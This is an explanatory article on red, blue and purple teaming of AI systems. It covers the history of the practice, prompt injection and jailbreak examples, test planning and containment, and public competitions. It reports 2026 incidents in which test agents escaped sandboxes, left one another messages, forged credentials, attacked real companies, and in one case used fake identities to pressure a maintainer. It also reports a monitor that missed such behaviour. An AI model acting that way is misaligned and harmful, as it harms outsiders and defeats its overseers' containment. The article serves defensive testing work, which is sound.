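# Red, blue and purple teaming of AI systems before deployment

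## What red, blue and purple teams are

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails. The people or programs that carry out the attacks form the red team. A blue team builds, tunes and runs the system's defences and responds to attacks. In purple teaming, the two teams share what they know so that each successful attack leads to a better defence. The term usually refers to an exercise rather than a standing team. A neutral group, called the control team or white team, sets the rules, knows what both sides are doing and can stop the exercise.

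Soldiers and network defenders worked this way long before AI developers did. AI companies now red-team their products before release, especially those built on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate text. The companies adopted the vocabulary along with the practice, but some of the terms don't fit AI systems.

### Where the colours come from

The colours go back to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army took up in the 1820s. *Kriegsspiel* (Kay, 2019) describes two sides commanding red and blue counters on a map. Each side gave written orders to an umpire, who moved the units and reported back. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) adds that blue stood for Prussia and red for the enemy.

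The RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US Air Force, used the scheme during the Cold War. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes three games about imagined European crises. One of them had seventeen participants and took about a month to prepare and run, with only two afternoons of play. A RED team played the Soviet Union, a BLUE team played the United States and Norway, and a CONTROL team played everyone else and ruled on what would have happened. RED and BLUE planned in separate rooms and then shared their plans in a joint seminar, a practice similar to what people now call purple teaming. Averch and Lavin thought such games predicted poorly and were useful mainly for raising questions that other methods could then test.

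Majumdar and colleagues date the first computer-security red teams to the US National Security Agency (NSA) in the 1980s. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) describes the best-known early exercise, held in 1997. An NSA Red Team, playing North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces, used off-the-shelf equipment to get into Defense Department networks and seriously degrade military command and control. One Red Team officer recalled having the Blue Team "on the run by the third day" while using about 30% of what the attackers had available. In 1998 the department set up its first joint cyber command.

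The US Army developed a different tradition alongside this one, also called red teaming. After the September 11 attacks and the intelligence failures over Iraq, it began teaching officers at Fort Leavenworth to challenge assumptions and argue the opposing case. This kind of red team looks for weaknesses in a plan, and its work may not involve computers at all. Much of today's argument about what AI red teaming should include comes from the differences between these two traditions.

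Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. According to Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, the team first looked for ordinary security holes and for inputs that fool simpler machine-learning models. The term reached a wider public in August 2023, when thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to test eight LLMs. Their challenges, as CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* describes them, ranged from getting a model to state a wrong answer to a maths problem to getting it to reveal a fake credit card number. (CSET is a policy research centre at Georgetown University.)

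### What the official definitions cover

NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a glossary that takes its definitions of the team colours from the vocabulary of US national security systems. It defines a red team as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". The team's objective is to demonstrate both the impact of successful attacks and what works for the defenders. People tend to forget the second part, which requires the team to report more than its successes.

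NIST defines *blue team* in two ways. In the familiar sense, a blue team defends an organisation against mock attackers over a significant period, in realistic conditions and under rules that a neutral group monitors. In the other sense, a blue team examines a customer's network for weaknesses and recommends fixes, often before any red team arrives. A consultant who reviews a chatbot's configuration and suggests repairs would be a blue team in this second sense, though an AI company would probably call the same person a red teamer. NIST also defines *white team* in two ways. It can mean the referees who enforce the rules, score the teams and keep the exercise from disrupting real operations, or the few people who know in advance about an unannounced test.

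*Article 1 Definitions* (2025), part of a European Union regulation on simulated attacks against financial firms, defines purple teaming as "a collaborative testing activity that involves both the testers and the blue team". It defines the blue team as defenders who are "not aware" of the test, which implies that purple teaming can start only after they learn of it.

Definitions of red teaming are looser for AI. NIST's entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes a "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help, but doesn't mention an adversary. In *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa, two officials at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, define the same activity as "third-party safety and security evaluation", which on its face would exclude Microsoft's in-house team. Neither definition settles what counts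 as AI red teaming, and NIST's *Glossary* warns against treating its entries as official or preferred definitions. A red team's independence greatly affects how much its results are worth, but it makes more sense to treat independence as a matter of degree than as a requirement for being a red team.

The table below compares the roles. In the table, a threat model describes who might attack or what might go wrong, along with any attacker's knowledge, access, effort and goal.

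| | Red team | Blue team | Purple teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find out how the system fails | Prevent, detect and limit failures | Turn each attack into a better defence |
| What each side knows | Whatever the threat model grants, from an ordinary user's view to full inside access | The system and its defences; often not the timing or method of the attack | Attackers and defenders share attacks, logs and defence designs |
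| Typical work | Devising attacks, varying them, reproducing the ones that succeed | Training refusals, tuning filters, restricting permissions, watching logs, handling incidents | Replaying an attack while defenders watch, changing a defence, attacking again |
| Output | Findings: reproducible failures with their conditions, severity and evidence | Working safeguards, alerts and response procedures | A repaired safeguard and the record of its retest |
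| Measure of success | Serious new failures, plus an honest account of what held | Fewer and less harmful breaches, with legitimate use unharmed | Fixes that also stop attacks the defenders never saw |
| Characteristic failure | Collecting showy breaks that lead to no repair | Blocking the exact attacks already seen, or blocking ordinary users too | Groupthink: attackers try only what the defenders have prepared for |

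The red team's measure of success is the easiest to abuse, because breaks are easy to count and counting them rewards teams for choosing easy targets. Members of a red team at Sandia, a US national laboratory, say in the lab's *Keep telling yourself* that they aim to keep good data, not to keep score. They tell the customer where and when they attacked and how long the defence lasted.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and prompt injections

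A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harmful behaviour by an AI system or its users. For a homework assistant that a school has configured to give hints and never full answers, the safeguards might be training that makes the model decline to write out solutions, a filter that checks each reply for a complete answer, and a log that a teacher reads weekly.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its makers trained or configured it to refuse. A pupil who finds a way of asking that reliably produces the finished essay has jailbroken the assistant.

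In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will process. For example, a pupil might innocently ask for a summary of a web page about volcanoes, unaware that the page's author has hidden a line telling any AI reader to end by recommending a brand of pencil. The summary then ends with that recommendation. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a more harmful case, in which a scammer emails someone whose AI assistant summarises their inbox, and hidden text in the email gets the assistant to present a malicious link. They say the attack exploits a common weakness in LLMs, which often have trouble distinguishing the instructions they should follow from the material they should only process.

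The pupil with the essay is attacking the system, while the pupil with the volcano page is the victim of someone else's attack. A safeguard that monitors pupils for misbehaviour would not stop the attack through the volcano page, because that pupil is not misbehaving.

### What changes when the target is a model

An LLM can give different answers to the same input because developers usually build some randomness into how it picks its words, so an attack that fails once may work on the next attempt. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* points out that a failure that occurs even once is possible. Testers can still miss possible failures if they make too few attempts. Suppose, for example, that a certain request gets a forbidden answer 1% of the time and that the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no forbidden answer in *n* tries is then 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 90% for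 ten tries and 37% for a hundred. Getting that chance below 5% takes roughly 300 tries for one phrasing of one request.

Spring and Bawa think people overstate this, because ordinary software is unpredictable too. In 2021 a flaw came to light in the popular web server NGINX that could let an attacker take over the whole machine by altering as little as one byte of input. Race conditions, which are errors that appear only when operations happen to run in the wrong order, are often hard to reproduce. Spring and Bawa are right that software testers have decades of relevant experience and that AI testers should use it. But a race condition is a defect that engineers can remove once they find it, whereas variation in a model's output is part of the design, so testers have to plan for it every time.

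The range of possible inputs is also open-ended. A tester can list the ways of incorrectly filling in a date or postcode on a web form, but an LLM accepts any text, and many models now accept images and sound too. Each new type of input needs its own testing. In one operation that Bullwinkel and colleagues report, a model that usually refused harmful written requests was much easier to jailbreak through its image input. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, attribute part of the difficulty to how these models learn. Training makes them good at predicting the next word in general, and because of that generality, no one can list in advance what they can do or will produce.

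Fixing a model also differs from fixing a conventional program. An engineer who patches a program changes particular lines of code and can usually work out what else depends on them. Retraining a model changes numbers that it uses in all of its answers. If the homework assistant is retrained to refuse essay requests more firmly, it may start refusing to explain what an essay is. Testers call this blocking of legitimate requests over-refusal. Sometimes a weakness is hard to separate from a useful quality. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models and found that the larger ones generally followed instructions better, which made them more helpful but may also have made them easier to jailbreak. Majumdar and colleagues therefore want every fix to be checked for new problems it may have introduced.

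Finally, an AI product has no obvious blue team. At a bank, the European Union's definitions cover recognisable departments such as the security operations centre, the helpdesk and the incident managers. For an AI product, the defenders are at least three groups with different tools. In the example of the malicious link in the email summary, model trainers can train the model to treat an email's contents as information rather than instructions. Product engineers can strip links from summaries regardless of what the model writes. Incident responders can notice the same suspicious link in many users' summaries and switch the feature off. Each group can reasonably believe that another is responsible for the problem. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. This keeps the red team's job well defined, but a finding has to reach the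 right team before anything improves.

### Hard cases

Practitioners mostly don't count running a fixed benchmark as red teaming. In such a benchmark, a developer runs a published list of harmful requests against a model and scores it by the share it refuses. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a benchmark can measure only the kinds of harm that somebody had already thought of. Verma and colleagues compare benchmarking to rerunning a program's existing tests, and red teaming to discovering new bugs and writing tests for them. NVIDIA adds that a low score on a security benchmark reveals weaknesses, but a perfect score does not show that a model is secure, because developers can patch or train it against the prompts in the list.

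Automated methods can blur red teaming into safety benchmarking, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which one model generates attacks, the target responds, and a third model judges whether the attack succeeded. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports 674 attacks and 7,727 trials against Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours, with roughly 85% of attacks succeeding. NVIDIA lists being manual among the defining traits of LLM red teaming, so it would presumably hesitate to call this red teaming. A workable test is whether the attacker, human or not, searches for failures by adapting to the target's responses, rather than replaying a stored list of attacks as a benchmark does.

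The definitions disagree about a developer who spends an afternoon attacking a filter she wrote herself. NIST's definition for AI would include her if the effort had some structure, Spring and Bawa's would exclude her, and the older definition requires an organised group. It seems fair to call the activity red teaming but not to call her a red team. She will try the attacks that occurred to her while she was building the filter, which are the ones it is most likely to stop. Her testing is still useful because it saves other people from having to find the easy failures, but she will learn little about what an outsider would find.

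In a bug bounty, a company pays anyone who reports a flaw under published rules. Participants have permission to attack the system and are real adversaries, but they don't follow a plan. They look where the rewards are, and nobody records where they looked and found nothing, so a lack of reports about part of the system may mean that it is sound or that no one tested it. A bounty with invited participants, a set target and a requirement to log failed attempts is, for practical purposes, a red team exercise.

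A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into the servers on which the model runs. It is red teaming in the oldest computing sense, and it is hardly optional for an AI company because, as CSET points out, an intruder who steals the model can run it without any of the developer's controls. But the servers can pass the test while the homework assistant still hands out essays, so a penetration test should be only one part of a red team exercise on an AI system.

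Confusingly, some research games use "red team" for the group that builds a deliberately flawed model and "blue team" for the group that investigates it to find the flaw.

### How much should a red team question?

Majumdar and colleagues think that AI developers have adopted the term "red teaming" but dropped most of the practice. They say it began as an exercise in critical thinking and belongs at the start of a project, when the project can still be stopped. They consider testing a finished model for bad outputs a small part of the job, which they call micro-level red teaming. They also describe a macro level, which follows a system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. For the homework assistant, the macro-level questions would include some that prompting the model can't answer, such as whether the school needs an AI tutor at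 all, whether pupils will come to rely on it too much, and what happens to their conversations when the school switches it off.

The complaint about narrowness has good support. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) finds that current work favours risks that are easy to measure, match regulations or have already caused public controversy. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says the field aims to cover a system's entire "harm surface" but lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. Testers who want full coverage but have no theory of what that includes will tend to test what is convenient.

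The historical argument is weaker than it looks. Fort Leavenworth supports Majumdar and colleagues, and the RAND games do to some extent, but the NSA team of 1997 was trying to break into networks and had not been asked to consider whether the Pentagon needed those networks. Both traditions are old, and a usage is not right for AI just because it is old.

A broad definition also creates a practical problem. If red teaming covers everything from the motives behind a project to the deletion of its data, a buyer who hears that a company red-teamed its product learns nothing about what anyone tried. CSET makes the related point that companies can interpret a regulation requiring "red-teaming" as they like if nobody has defined the term. CSET's complaint about current practice differs from that of Majumdar and colleagues. It objects that testing by prompts alone has dropped the security half of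 the subject, including theft of the model and tampering with its training data. Majumdar and colleagues concede that their programme would be hard to coordinate and that cybersecurity methods may not transfer cleanly to AI.

The system sits between the model and the whole project, and consists of the model together with its filters, tools, data sources and users. Bullwinkel and colleagues work mostly at this level, for strong reasons. The same LLM can help with short stories or summarise patient records. The second use is far more dangerous, but only a test that includes the setting can show this. In one operation, they reached private user data by combining weaknesses in the model's handling of text with weaknesses in the surrounding software, a route that a test of the model alone would have missed.

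A test shortly before release should therefore cover at least the system. Another red team should examine whether to build the system at all, but it should meet much earlier and report to someone with the power to cancel the project. By the time a finished product is waiting for approval, developers have usually settled that question by spending the money to build it. NVIDIA advises testers to specify which kind of red teaming they mean, because different audiences will assume different kinds.

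## Planning a test: target, threat model, rules and containment

Planners of a red team exercise decide what question to ask, which version of the system to test, what kind of attacker to imitate, what will count as a failure, and what rules participants will follow. Each decision narrows the next. Planners also have to contain the test, which became urgent in 2026, when AI agents (systems that act through tools, for example by running code or browsing the web) attacked real companies' computers during tests run by the agents' developers.

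### Four questions, four set-ups

| Question | Set-up | Source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Can users misuse the system? | The finished product with every safeguard on; testers type what a user could type | The user |
| Can outsiders hijack it? | The finished product with its usual permissions; testers control only an email, web page or file that it will read | Someone other than the user |
| Does the model itself act outside its instructions? | Ordinary or frustrating tasks and no attacker; testers read what the model did | The model |
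| What could it do with no safeguards? | Filters off, good tools, plenty of time | None; the test measures ability |

The four questions are best asked separately because their set-ups interfere with one another. If testers urge a model to break a rule, they can't tell whether it would have done so unprompted. A test with the filters switched off also can't show whether a user could get past them.

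Tests of the model's own conduct are the hardest to design. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or security measures, although neither the operator nor an attacker directed it to. To look for such incidents, testers give the model work that tempts it to cheat. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges that before its own incidents it had never tried a hacking exercise with mixed signs of being real and being simulated. It has since built simulated exercises whose only solution lies outside the permitted targets. In these exercises, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The lower figure is hard to interpret because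 the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

A developer needs to test a model without safeguards to learn what its filters have to hold back, and therefore how strong they must be. But these tests are also the most dangerous to run, and the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all came from them. The testers were trying to measure the models' capabilities and learned by accident how the models would use them.

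### Choosing the target

Testers can work with a model in several forms. A bare model has its safety training but none of a product's filters, monitoring or standing instructions. Testing it shows what the training achieves alone, and can start before the product exists. A helpful-only version refuses little or nothing, so testers can measure its abilities without spending time on jailbreaks. The full product is slower to test and changes often, but it is what users and attackers will encounter. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites outside evaluations of pre-release models, helpful-only versions and models that developers use only internally. Two reports that name the same model may therefore cover different forms of it.

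Test results can differ greatly depending on whether a model is tested with the software, instructions and filters used in deployment. After its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during an exercise, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computer infrastructure in the same kind of exercise. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adding ChatGPT's ordinary software and standing instructions could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth.

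An alarming result for a bare model may be a poor guide to what customers will see. It is worse to assume that a clean result for the product covers the developer's own staff, who may run the model without the product's filters, or a thief who copies it. A clean result for the bare model also doesn't cover the product's tools and data sources.

If a helpful-only version can't do something after a serious attempt with good tools, a version that sometimes refuses probably can't either. This inference fails if removing the refusals made the model less capable, so testers should compare the two versions on harmless tasks.

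A plan that calls for "safeguards off" should also list which safeguards are on, which are off, and who approved turning them off. The models in Anthropic's incidents, for example, ran without filters or live monitoring but kept their safety training. After Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's governance of such approvals.

### Skill, access, time and budget

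An email assistant that reads a user's inbox and can send replies might be attacked by a bored stranger who sends a single email and never sees the result, or by a criminal group that buys the product, tries thousands of emails on its own copy and sends the victim only the best one. Planning for the stranger takes little work, and the findings are hard to dismiss as far-fetched. Planning for the criminal group takes more, but the result stays valid for longer because attackers share their methods, and an amateur can soon reuse what took an expert weeks to find.

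It often helps to give testers more access than the attacker would have. If they can see how a filter works, they can skip the guesswork that a patient attacker would eventually get through. They then have to report this extra access with their findings, or readers will assume that any user could do the same.

Time and budget limits deserve particular care when an AI agent is the attacker or the target. AISI found that raising the usual caps on an agent's computing power changes how capable it appears. In Anthropic's incidents, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a one-hour test could easily have shown no problems. The plan should also fix the number of attempts, because nobody can interpret a success rate without it.

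Testing an agent requires a second threat model, covering the damage the agent could do during the test. The Australian government's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), tells testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access.

### Defining failure before the test

People argue about what counts as a failure once they know the results, because the red team wants its finding to count and the product team wants to ship. For the email assistant, "sends text from the inbox to an address the user has not approved" leaves much less room for argument than "leaks private data".

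Severity should depend on the harm a failure could have done, since the harm it did is partly luck. AISI graded its July incident this way, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer refused it. On a scale of actual damage, that attempt would score close to zero. Google seems to have used a more lenient standard. According to a press report quoted on the software developer Willison's blog, Google's models got into protected systems during tests in May, and the company did not think this warranted public disclosure.

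Explanations of a failure can also change. In July Anthropic judged its incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' conduct. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been reckless. A severity grade based on the July explanation would have been too low. It is safer to grade what the system did and record the suspected reasons separately.

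The plan must name the result that would block release and the person who may overrule it. It should also make severe findings hard to dismiss. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes human reviewers who dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so some of those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Requiring a second signature for a dismissal would take very little effort.

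### Who knows, who stops it and where findings go

The control team decides how much to tell the defenders. An unannounced test checks whether they notice an attack. It also wastes their time and creates a risk that they will mistake a real attack for the exercise, so the control team needs a quick way to tell the two apart. A first test of a new product is rarely worth running unannounced, because the defenders will learn more from watching it.

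Anyone monitoring a test should be able to stop it, but very few people should be able to restart it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is useful because it makes staff pause when they are unsure. An agent can still do a lot in 30 minutes, though, and OpenAI wants to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

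Findings can be dangerous, so a working jailbreak should go only to the people who will fix or retest it. A general description can circulate more widely. If the test affected outsiders, they should be told before anything is published. AISI notified GitHub, the code-sharing site its agents had misused, before publishing. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the victims.

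The system under test mustn't be able to read the findings. In AISI's tests, one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. OpenAI's agents read a published paper and code describing how their exercise was graded, then spent days trying to satisfy a rule that OpenAI's version of the exercise didn't contain.

### The incidents of 2026

AI agents at OpenAI broke through a boundary that the company had tested. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws, and most of the trouble came from a research model that it never intended to release. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without internet access. But the sandboxes could reach an internal server that supplied software packages and could itself reach the internet. The agents exploited previously unknown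 flaws in the server to get online and to leave one another messages. In July they broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions to the exercises, and they later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Of the exercises that the agents discussed in their messages, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

OpenAI had warnings. In late May one of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the package server. Security staff closed a known route out, rebuilt the server and let the tests resume, but the people leading the response didn't know what the messages meant. By 8 July the agents had found new routes. OpenAI didn't connect its tests to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

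OpenAI then paused some of its training, built stronger isolation and began requiring automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning in all tests where they use tools. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated on site.

At Anthropic, a misconfiguration gave models internet access during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environment, and the prompt told the models that they had no internet access. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with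 several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two victims that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

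The false statement in the prompt explains only part of this. When Anthropic re-ran sections of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model continued much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic paused its outside hacking tests and resumed them after asking its partners to commit to new containment practices. It now runs a live monitor on its own tests that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person.

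Meta's incident involved the same supplier, Irregular. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access, and that the model exploited a flaw in a third party's service. Irregular said that this was the same issue Anthropic had disclosed and that the model had not escaped a sandbox. It promised a paper on safe testing, and Meta said it was investigating. Irregular also ran the Google tests in May, but in those the models ended each intrusion after determining that the systems were real. A developer that hires an evaluator still has to check the containment itself, because one supplier's error can affect all of its customers.

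AISI wanted to see what a capable human attacker could do with these models, so it deliberately gave agents internet access and had the developers' filters switched off. It tested seven models in 122 runs of hacking exercises. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent invented fake identities to press a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and AISI concedes that it was too slow to revisit a risk it had accepted for weaker models. It paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its work.

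### Keeping a test contained

The safest test environment contains no real systems. In some of its later tests, Anthropic had a second language model write the response to every action the tested model took, so the tested model could not reach any outside system. A simulation is less realistic, and a model that notices it may behave differently. This is a serious drawback when testing what a model will do when it believes the stakes are real, but it is better than letting the model attack someone outside the test.

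When agents need to run real software, the test should have no direct or indirect live network route. OpenAI's sandbox had no internet connection of its own, but the package server provided one, so planners have to trace what each permitted service can reach. AISI had opened internet access so that agents could download tools. Copying those tools into the environment beforehand would meet much of that need. Anthropic now asks its partners to allow only the connection to the model itself and to verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape first, under close supervision, offline and ideally inside a second sandbox.

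The exercises should be solvable, and the agent should have a way to give up. In Anthropic's January incident, a model broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task. At AISI, faulty prompts sometimes led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Fixing the tasks won't be enough, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because these still apply if someone has misconfigured the network. "You do not have internet access" would then be false and misleading. Instructions don't enforce limits, though, and the Australian guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

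Testers need a live monitor that can end a run, in addition to logs. At AISI, general network monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. OpenAI found that monitors reading its models' reasoning worked very well on its incident. Anthropic, however, ran similar monitors after the fact and found that they would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. A monitor should therefore also check actions and network traffic, which don't depend on how the model describes what it is doing.

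Finally, staff should rehearse stopping a test. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Short-lived passwords and keys help because operators can revoke them quickly. Wiping the environment between runs also helps. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one OpenAI model made itself a new administrator credential from material that earlier agents had left behind. NIST, NSA and CISA want operators to verify and strengthen containment before they resume, and OpenAI's restart in July shows that this is harder than it sounds. These precautions also have to start well before the release test, because OpenAI's agents began using the package server for messages during training.

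### A test plan in outline

This plan is for the email assistant. The product and all the figures are invented.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Question | Can an outsider who sends an email make the assistant act against its user? |
| Left to other tests | Misuse by the user, the model's own conduct, abilities without safeguards |
| Target | Release candidate 3: the full product, with the filters, instructions and permissions customers will get |
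| Attacker | Skilled; owns a copy of the product and knows the filter's design; two testers for ten days, plus 5,000 automated attempts |
| Failure | The assistant sends inbox text to an unapproved address, deletes mail, or shows the user a planted link |
| Severity | Critical: private text leaves or mail disappears without any action by the user. Serious: the harm needs one click. Minor: a distorted summary and no loss |
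| Blocks release | One reproducible critical finding or three serious ones, until a retest passes; only the named release owner may overrule this, in writing |
| Who knows | The control team knows everything; the defenders know the week but not the hour |
| Environment | Invented inboxes, a simulated mail server and no outside connection; the control team checks the seal before each session |
| Records | Every input, output, action and connection attempt, in a log the assistant can't read or alter |
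| Stop | Any attempt to contact a real address or machine ends the run automatically; anyone watching may also stop it |
| Restart | The head of the control team decides, after staff have found the cause and rechecked the seal |
| Findings | Working attacks go to four named people; product staff get general descriptions; affected outsiders hear the same day |
| Approval | The release owner and the head of the control team sign and date the plan before the first attack |

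## The red team's work: finding failures

A test plan defines what to attack and what counts as a failure, but the red team still has to think of the attacks. Ideas can come from subject experts, public competitions or automated attackers. An attack is of little use to the blue team until someone has reproduced the failure and written it up.

Current practice grew out of two methods from 2022. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues paid crowdworkers to provoke a model into harmful replies. Perez and colleagues had one language model write large numbers of attacks on another. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports that crowdworkers tended to reuse a few templates. Developers have since moved towards specialists with detailed briefs, competitions with prizes, and automated attackers that use each reply to revise their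 next attempt.

The brief given to attackers affects what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. The briefs ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and the time allowed ranged from half an hour to two weeks. The researchers then rewrote five real briefs into 45 versions, gave each to the same AI attacker, and launched 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the brief named the harm very broadly or very precisely than when it fell in between. They also succeeded more often when the brief included examples, and less often when it defined the harm. People may respond to briefs differently from an AI attacker, but a red team can guard against this framing effect with little effort by using more than one brief and filing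 each with its results.

### Experts

A red team recruits for the harms in its test plan, pairing people who know the subject with people who know how to attack models. A chemist may be no better than anyone else at getting past a model's refusals, but can tell whether the answer would work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a pairing for its open-weight model, which anyone can download. Child safety specialists and experienced model testers wrote the prompts together, staying within the legal limits on such testing.

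Sometimes novices do the attacking instead of experts. Reflection also tested whether Beam would help a novice plan a biological attack more than a rival model, Kimi K3, would. Twenty people with no scientific training, ten for each model, had five hours to write a plan. Outside specialists helped to write the marking scheme and left out several key steps so that it would not be dangerous. This division of labour suits a threat model in which the attacker is a novice, because an expert tester would unconsciously fill the gaps in the model's answers. Reflection acknowledges that twenty people are too few for firm conclusions.

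Larger exercises need support staff as well as experts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes an exercise on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants received a sample plan beforehand, so they knew how much detail to give, and worked for six hours on the first day. One group returned for four more hours to revisit its plans with a model whose real name the organisers concealed. Each facilitator supported 5 to 15 participants, solving technical problems and checking that each plan was complete before the session closed. The exercise produced 6,829 conversations, so a team planning a similar one should allow staff time for reading the conversations as well as for attacking the model.

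Testing a developer's safeguards can take much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming organisations worked for more than a month before the model's release. Their testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and saw at once how the filters had labelled each attempt. OpenAI likes to rehire organisations that already know its systems because it saves time, but this brings fewer fresh ideas and possibly less independence.

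No company can employ every expert it needs. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announces gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, with no conditions on their research, and a network of specialists who can join individual exercises. Bullwinkel and colleagues, drawing on Microsoft's earlier work, say automation can help cover more of the possible risks but call the human element crucial. Experts are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to save them for attacks and judgements that need their knowledge.

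### Public competitions

A competition brings in people the developer would never have thought to hire. In late 2025 Gray Swan, a company that runs such contests and sells automated attack tools, held a three-week prompt injection competition with a $40,000 prize pool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's design and results.

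The organisers wrote 41 scenarios for AI agents: 18 in which the agent used tools such as email or shopping software, 15 in which it worked on code, and 8 in which it operated a computer through the screen. In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of material that the agent would read. The attack had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check urgent emails, and a fake marketing email gets it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

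Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and adjust the attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge checked whether its reply concealed this. The organisers hid the models' names to stop participants from favouring or avoiding particular companies.

After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts by 464 participants, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. All 13 models, which are now old, failed at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Participants kept succeeding at a roughly steady pace, so they had not run out of attacks when the competition ended.

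The conditions favored the attackers, who saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Most models also ran with extended reasoning switched off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

Competitions are most useful for producing ideas that the developer's own staff have missed. The organisers of HackAPrompt, an earlier contest, believed their ten challenges were robust, but *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports that competitors solved nine of them within days. Much of the value comes from very few people. Dziemian and colleagues found five attack templates that worked across several scenarios and models with hardly any changes, and four of the five each came from a single participant.

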